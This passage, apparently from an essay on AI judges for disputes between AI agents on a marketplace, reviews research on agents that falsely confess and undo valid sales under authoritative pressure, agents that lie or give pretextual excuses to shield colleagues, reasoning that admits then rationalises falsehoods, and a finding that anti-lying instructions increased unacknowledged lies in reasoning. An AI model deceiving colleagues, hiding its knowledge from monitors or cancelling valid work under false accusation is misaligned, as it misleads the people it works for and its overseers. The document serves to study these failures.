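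The exact rates won't carry over to a marketplace. Mao and colleagues designed the accusations to be hard to check, and they used another language model to decide what counted as acceptance. That model agreed with experts in 85% of the runs they audited. But their results suggest that how a judge asks matters. Damage was greater when the accusation came from someone in authority than under any other kind of pressure they tried. A platform's judge is an authority, so asking "Why did you break the deal?" may lead a seller's agent to confess even if it kept the deal. It would be safer to ask the agent to list the offers it accepted and the message that ended each one.

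Some of the stronger models cited the evidence that supported their work and then damaged it anyway, so a judge shouldn't treat a "correction" as an admission of wrongdoing. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence similarly bars using repairs made after an accident to prove that someone was negligent. The danger is greater for a seller's agent, because the correction can itself be a defection. If a rival falsely accuses the agent of promising one phone to two buyers, and the agent responds by cancelling a valid sale, the false accusation has provoked it into breaking a deal.

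Mao and colleagues tested some protections on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. One was a written rule that the agent must present new, checkable evidence before it undoes verified work. The rule reduced their severity score for false confessions by about 57%. Another was software that blocked irreversible actions when the recent transcript looked like a false confession or showed the agent ignoring evidence, and it reduced the resulting harm by about 74%. They didn't test true accusations. An agent that follows the rule might also deny real faults, so it isn't clear how much stronger a confession would be as evidence if agents had such protection.

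### Telling a lie from an error

Suppose the phone seller's agent says the first buyer cancelled, but the buyer never did. The agent may have lied or misread a message. If the norm forbids deceiving buyers, the judge has to find out what the agent knew. The judge doesn't have to do this if the norm forbids breaking deals, because a seller that promised one phone twice broke a deal whatever it believed.

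Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) offer a procedure for this in *Trilemma*. They simulated an office in which AI agents divide up work for four employees. Private messages show that two of them, Alice and Carol, want to avoid their colleague Bob because he has harassed them. One of the women has to work with him, and the other agents keep asking for reasons. Nobody tells the women's agents to lie, but each can invent a reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or give in.

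The procedure has two stages. The judge first checks whether a claim contradicts information that the agent already had, such as a message saying that Alice is unprepared for the task she wants. If it does, the judge looks in the agent's written reasoning, which the model produces before it answers, for a sign that it knew the claim was false. Applied to the phone seller, this gives three possible findings:

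| What the agent had read | What its reasoning contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that contradicts the claim | No sign that it knew better | An error, as far as the record goes |
| A message that contradicts the claim | No sign that it noticed | Unresolved |
| A message that contradicts the claim | An acknowledgement that the claim is false | A lie |

The middle row is a common case. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims. Twenty had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. The other 21 had read the fact that contradicted their claim but didn't mention the conflict. They may have overlooked it or found a reason to discount it.

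Even an acknowledgement can be hard to interpret. In 18 of the 20 cases the agent went on to argue away its doubts, and in 12 it came to treat the false claim as true. One agent noted that calling Carol "strong" for a task would contradict the evidence, then concluded that saying so was not a lie. A judge that read only the last lines of the reasoning would find an honest mistake, because it would miss the earlier lines, where the agent recognized the truth and looked for a reason to disregard it.

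Another 66 agents misled their colleagues without saying anything false, by presenting a true but minor consideration as their real reason. Checking claims against the record can't catch this, but comparing an agent's behavior with and without the suspected motive sometimes can. In a separate experiment, a colleague asked Alice for help at 4 pm, and Bob then proposed the same hour for his first meeting with Alice. GPT-5.6 Sol's agent cited the earlier request as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs. When Taraz and colleagues removed the wish to avoid Bob, agents usually just asked the colleague to reschedule. The difference showed that the earlier request was an excuse, but a judge can make this comparison only if it can rerun the agent.

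The second stage requires access to the agent's reasoning, which the companies behind several leading models don't show in full. Even visible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a seller's owner who stores it could edit it. Reading it for evidence of guilt may also teach agents to leave that evidence out. When the researchers added "never lie on Alice's behalf" to the instructions, about as many agents made false claims as before (28 and 30 out of 100), but the number that did so without acknowledging it rose from 9 to 16. The sample is too small to settle the point, but a platform that convicts only on an acknowledged lie gives agents a reason not to acknowledge their lies.

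### Whether instructions change the threshold

Telling a judge to convict only "beyond reasonable doubt" is the simplest way to set its standard, but none of the studies described here gave a judge the same cases under two standards and measured whether its threshold moved by the right amount. The closest evidence, which is about other instructions, is mixed. A written rule made agents much less likely to confess falsely, but an order not to lie had no clear effect on lying. A checklist helped one of Advani's judges and harmed another.

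Jeong and Lee's experiment comes nearest to testing this, because they also tried a milder version of the defence lawyer. With that version, Qwen's False Guilty Rate on the real acquittals rose from 16.7% to 58.8%, so instructions can greatly shift the balance between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. But Jeong and Lee changed how hard the lawyer argued, not the standard the judge was told to apply, and nobody could have predicted the resulting balance from the wording. When they added the full-strength lawyer to the specially trained model, it acquitted 99.6% of guilty defendants in one dataset.

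A researcher could test this directly with little effort by describing a market in which half of the accused agents are defectors and each independent witness has a likelihood ratio of 4. One report then makes defection 80% probable, and two reports make it 94% probable. A judge told to convict when defection is more likely than not should convict on one report, while a judge told to require a probability of 91% should convict only on two. If a judge convicts the same agents under both instructions, the stated standard has not affected its decisions. A judge that failed this test could hardly be trusted with a messy log. Passing it would not be enough, though, because real evidence doesn't come with a stated likelihood ratio.

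### When someone may have planted the evidence

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that sets out how it wants the model to think and behave. In it, Anthropic warns that Claude often has little context and can't always check claims, gather more information or consult anyone before acting on apparent wrongdoing. Someone may be deceiving Claude to provoke a harmful intervention, which can be hard to detect from inside one conversation, and many copies of the model may repeat the same mistake. Anthropic therefore prefers that Claude raise concerns, ask questions or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own initiative. It also asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, partly because it doesn't think the model's judgement is good enough yet.

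An AI judge on a platform is in a different position because the platform has authorised it to make findings. But it can be deceived in the same way, and anyone who plants a record to frame someone wants the intervention Anthropic warns about. If the judge can neither check who made the record nor hear from the accused, Anthropic's reasoning supports asking for more evidence or referring the case to a person rather than convicting. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, so a platform would still have to test how Claude responds to planted evidence.

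### What calibration can repair

A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. A platform can calibrate an overconfident judge by auditing old cases. Suppose the judge reported a probability of 0.95 in 200 cases, and an audit finds that 140 of the accused had defected. The platform should then read 0.95 as 0.70 and stop convicting at that level. If the platform audits only convictions and finds about 33 in a row without a mistake, it can say with 95% confidence that at least 91% of the judge's convictions are right.

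This works only while the base rate stays the same. If rivals flood the platform with false complaints, a larger share of the accused will be honest, and a reported 0.95 that used to mean 0.70 will mean something lower. The platform therefore has to repeat its audits, especially after a jump in complaints.

Calibration also can't give a judge information it failed to extract from the log. Once calibrated, a judge that barely distinguishes false success from real success would report nearly the same middling probability for everyone and almost never reach 0.91. This is better than convicting with false confidence, but the judge would rarely convict actual defectors.

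Asking several models how confident they are and combining their answers does not replace an audit. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) have one model name a culprit, then show its answer to several evaluators and weight their votes by reported confidence. They found that neither the first answer nor the vote was accurate enough to use as the verdict, and got better results by retraining the first model on the evaluators' criticism. The evaluators had all seen the first answer, so a judge that treated their agreement as independent support would be making the same mistake as counting copied complaints as separate evidence.

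### Abstention and human appeal

A judge should also be able to say that it can't tell. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has a model test one possible failure at a time, for example that some agent departed from the task's requirements. The model must answer that the log supports the claim, contradicts it, or contains too little evidence either way. It is asked which agent was responsible only if the log supports the claim. This may keep the judge from naming a culprit when there is none, which the language-model judge did in Du and Chen's tests.

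Abstention helps the accused seller only if the buyer carries the burden of proof. If the platform suspends the seller while it waits for more evidence, the seller is punished without any standard of proof being met. The platform also needs to track how often the judge abstains, because a judge that abstains in every difficult case leaves those cases for someone else to decide.

A person usually hears appeals and can correct many of an AI judge's mistakes. When the Qwen judge with its defence lawyer tries equal numbers of innocent and guilty agents, about 80% of its convictions are correct. Suppose that 80% of convicted agents appeal, and that reviewers free 90% of the innocent agents who appeal and mistakenly free 10% of the guilty ones. The share of innocent agents who are convicted would fall from 16.7% to 4.7% after appeals, and 93% of the remaining convictions would be correct, just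 above the required 91%. If only 5% of the accused were guilty, only 42% of the convictions remaining after the same appeals process would be correct.

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect reviewers that good. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, or 27 minutes each. Half an hour of an expert's time may cost more than the seller earns on a $200 phone. A platform could allow appeals only against suspensions and let smaller sanctions expire, as long as it kept those sanctions small.

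An appeal is useful only if the agent's owner knows about the verdict and can see the evidence behind it. The reviewer should read that evidence before the AI judge's explanation, for the same reason that Advani's best judge did better without the closing message. Appeals mainly correct wrongful guilty verdicts, because a defector that the judge has cleared won't complain. To find defectors the judge missed, the platform has to let accusers appeal too, or have people recheck a random sample of the cases in which the judge found nothing wrong.
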